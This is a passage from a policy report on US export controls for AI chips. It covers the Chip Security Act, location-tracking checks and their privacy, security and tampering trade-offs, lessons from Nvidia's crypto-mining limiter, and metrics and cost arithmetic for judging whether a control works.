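| Chip Security Act | Requires exported AI chips to have location tracking or stock checks, under rules the Commerce Department would write |
| MATCH Act | Presses allies to restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips |

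The text of the defense bill, released on 8 December, covers all three subjects, and the House could vote on it within days, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. A former White House official told them that the bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access. The bill was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the chip measures have a good chance of becoming law.

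The Chip Security Act's effect would depend on choices it leaves to the Commerce Department. The version the House committee passed in March gave the department up to a year to require a security mechanism. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the possible mechanisms as inspections, statements by companies and location signals from the chips. Relying on company statements would add almost nothing, because smugglers already get servers by making false ones.

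The chip industry has disagreed about whether tracking is practical. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia among its members, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this," though he has nothing in writing. Nvidia's decision to make customers use its own tracking software makes it hard to argue that the basic idea is infeasible, but it doesn't show that the software can withstand a determined smuggler.

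### Are leaky controls worth having?

Supporters of the current controls argue that a control can be useful without stopping every chip. If smuggling raises the price by 30%, a company with a fixed budget can buy 23% fewer chips, and if it doubles the price, the company can buy half as many. Smuggled chips also arrive late and without Nvidia's support. Chinese developers have accepted this because they badly wanted American hardware. Of 22 notable AI models that Grunewald and Fist say were developed only in China by early 2025, just two were trained on Chinese chips.

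Critics reply that the controls are weakening this preference and that it won't last. Chinese companies supplied 41% of China's AI server chips in 2025, by Mills's figures, while Nvidia's share fell from about 95% in 2022 to 55%. On this view, the controls work like a tariff that protects Chinese chip makers from their strongest competitor. Huang has argued that broad restrictions push other countries to build their own technology and cost American companies the revenue that pays for their research. The high prices that hurt Chinese AI companies also make smuggling more profitable.

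Market share alone can't settle this, because a larger share of a market that controls have kept small may still mean less computing power. Beijing has also held back imports that Washington allowed. Mills reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November 2026, waiting to enter mainland China. Lifting US controls therefore wouldn't simply restore Nvidia's sales. Critics can reply that the controls taught Beijing not to depend on American chips. That is probably partly right, although China was subsidising its own chip makers years before 2022. The MATCH Act would in effect address this objection by making it harder for Chinese factories to produce substitutes.

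Supporters of location checks think both sides are arguing about controls whose effects nobody can observe. If chips reported where they were, officials could approve sales to Malaysia faster and identify diverted chips later. Grunewald and Fist add that the reports would show which exporter had supplied each missing chip. That would deter a large reseller, which needs Nvidia to keep supplying it, more than a shell company that plans to place only one order.

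The main objections to location checks concern privacy, security and tampering:

- **Privacy:** A bare location check needs only a random number, a signature and a time. Fleet Intelligence also gathers data about the servers, which could reveal how heavily a customer is using them. Seyfferth (2026), in *Nvidia will KI-Cloud-Anbieter außerhalb der USA zur Standortprüfung seiner Chips verpflichten*, advises companies that rent these servers to find out what it collects. A government could reduce the problem by requiring the location check and nothing else.
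- **Security:** Software that only reports a location gives an attacker less to exploit than software that can switch a chip off. An off switch would make controls stronger, but anyone who stole the means to operate it could shut down thousands of lawful servers. Fear of one also gives foreign buyers a reason to choose other chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in the H20, which Nvidia denied having built.
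- **Tampering:** A smuggler can alter the software on a server but still can't make a distant chip answer quickly. The obvious attack is to extract a chip's key and put a copy in a machine near the trusted computer. If every chip has its own key, the smuggler has to repeat this for each one. A flaw in the way Nvidia stores the keys could make that much cheaper.

Location checks look worth adding, mainly because they would direct scarce inspectors to the right buildings. They can't do much about the hundreds of thousands of chips that have probably reached China already. A chip that stops reporting its location also remains usable unless the manufacturer builds in an off switch, which creates the security problem.

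### What mining teaches

Nvidia's experience with miners suggests that even the first sale is hard to track. The company never knew who had bought its gaming cards, even though it watched its sales channel closely and had a strong commercial reason to find out. It also tried to limit what buyers did with the cards, but programmers had largely defeated its hash-rate limiter within 15 months.

AI servers should be easier to track than desktop graphics cards because there are far fewer of them and each costs far more. The 80,000 chips in Epoch AI's figure for the Super Micro case would fill about 10,000 servers, while the industry shipped about 12.3 million desktop graphics cards a quarter during the last mining boom. A $500 check would add 0.2% to the cost of a $227,000 server but 72% to the cost of a $699 card.

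Servers are also harder to hide and to run without help. A miner can run a card in a bedroom, but a thousand AI servers need an industrial power supply, cooling and people who can fix them. Smugglers' customers give up Nvidia's support, although independent repair shops in China partly make up for it. A large power supply can help reveal where servers are, but American inspectors in China are not free to look for one.

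Diversion is harder to compare with mining because it is a crime. Anybody could buy a card and mine, but fear of prison keeps many ordinary companies out of diversion, which probably makes the trade smaller than it would be if it were legal. Its illegality also makes it harder to measure, since smugglers try to leave no record, whereas mining left a public one in the hash rate.

The remote-access rule also differs from the hash-rate limiter in who enforces it. The limiter ran on cards that miners controlled, while a cloud company enforces the remote-access rule on machines it controls and can lose its supply of chips if it is caught cheating. A customer can lie about its ownership but can't download a program that removes the rule.

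The mining comparison fits restricted gaming cards best. An RTX 5090 is small, is sold to anonymous customers in ordinary shops and is worth several thousand dollars more in China. Measures for AI servers, such as site inspections, would do little to stop someone carrying a few cards onto a plane.

### Measuring whether a control works

A control should reduce diversion or make it more expensive without harming lawful buyers too much. Four metrics cover most of these effects, but each can change for reasons unrelated to the control.

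| Measure | What to calculate | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share diverted | Diverted chips ÷ all chips sold to the places smugglers buy from | Smugglers may have moved to another region, or investigators may be missing more |
| Markup | Price of a complete server in China ÷ price of the same server elsewhere − 1 | Chinese demand may have grown, or Beijing may have restricted imports |
| Delay | Months between a chip's release and its use in large numbers in China | The chip may have been scarce everywhere |
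| Cost to lawful buyers | Checks, software, paperwork and time spent waiting | Buyers who gave up don't appear in the records |

The share of chips diverted should be calculated from sales to the places where smugglers operate, not worldwide sales. If smugglers take 50,000 of the million chips sold to Southeast Asia in a year, that is 5% of the region's chips but a much smaller share of the world's. A control that stopped half of this smuggling would barely change the worldwide figure.

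Reading the measures together also helps. If the markup rises while the number of diverted chips falls, the control is probably making smuggling harder. If both rise, Chinese demand has probably grown. If the markup falls while the number of diverted chips keeps growing, the control is probably failing.

Delays can cost more than the check that causes them. If a new check costs $200 a chip and halves the diversion in this example, it costs $200 million a year and stops 25,000 chips from being diverted, or $8,000 for each one. If it also delays every delivery by 30 days, and lawful buyers could have rented out their chips for $2 an hour, they lose $1,440 a chip, or about $1.37 billion on the 950,000 chips that were never going to be smuggled. The cost of stopping one diversion then rises to about $63,000, more than brokers were charging for a smuggled H100.

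Buyers who know about the wait can order a month earlier, so the actual loss would be smaller, but the delay could still easily cost more than the check. Cutting the delay from 30 days to seven would save lawful buyers up to $1,100 a chip, more than five times the price of the check.
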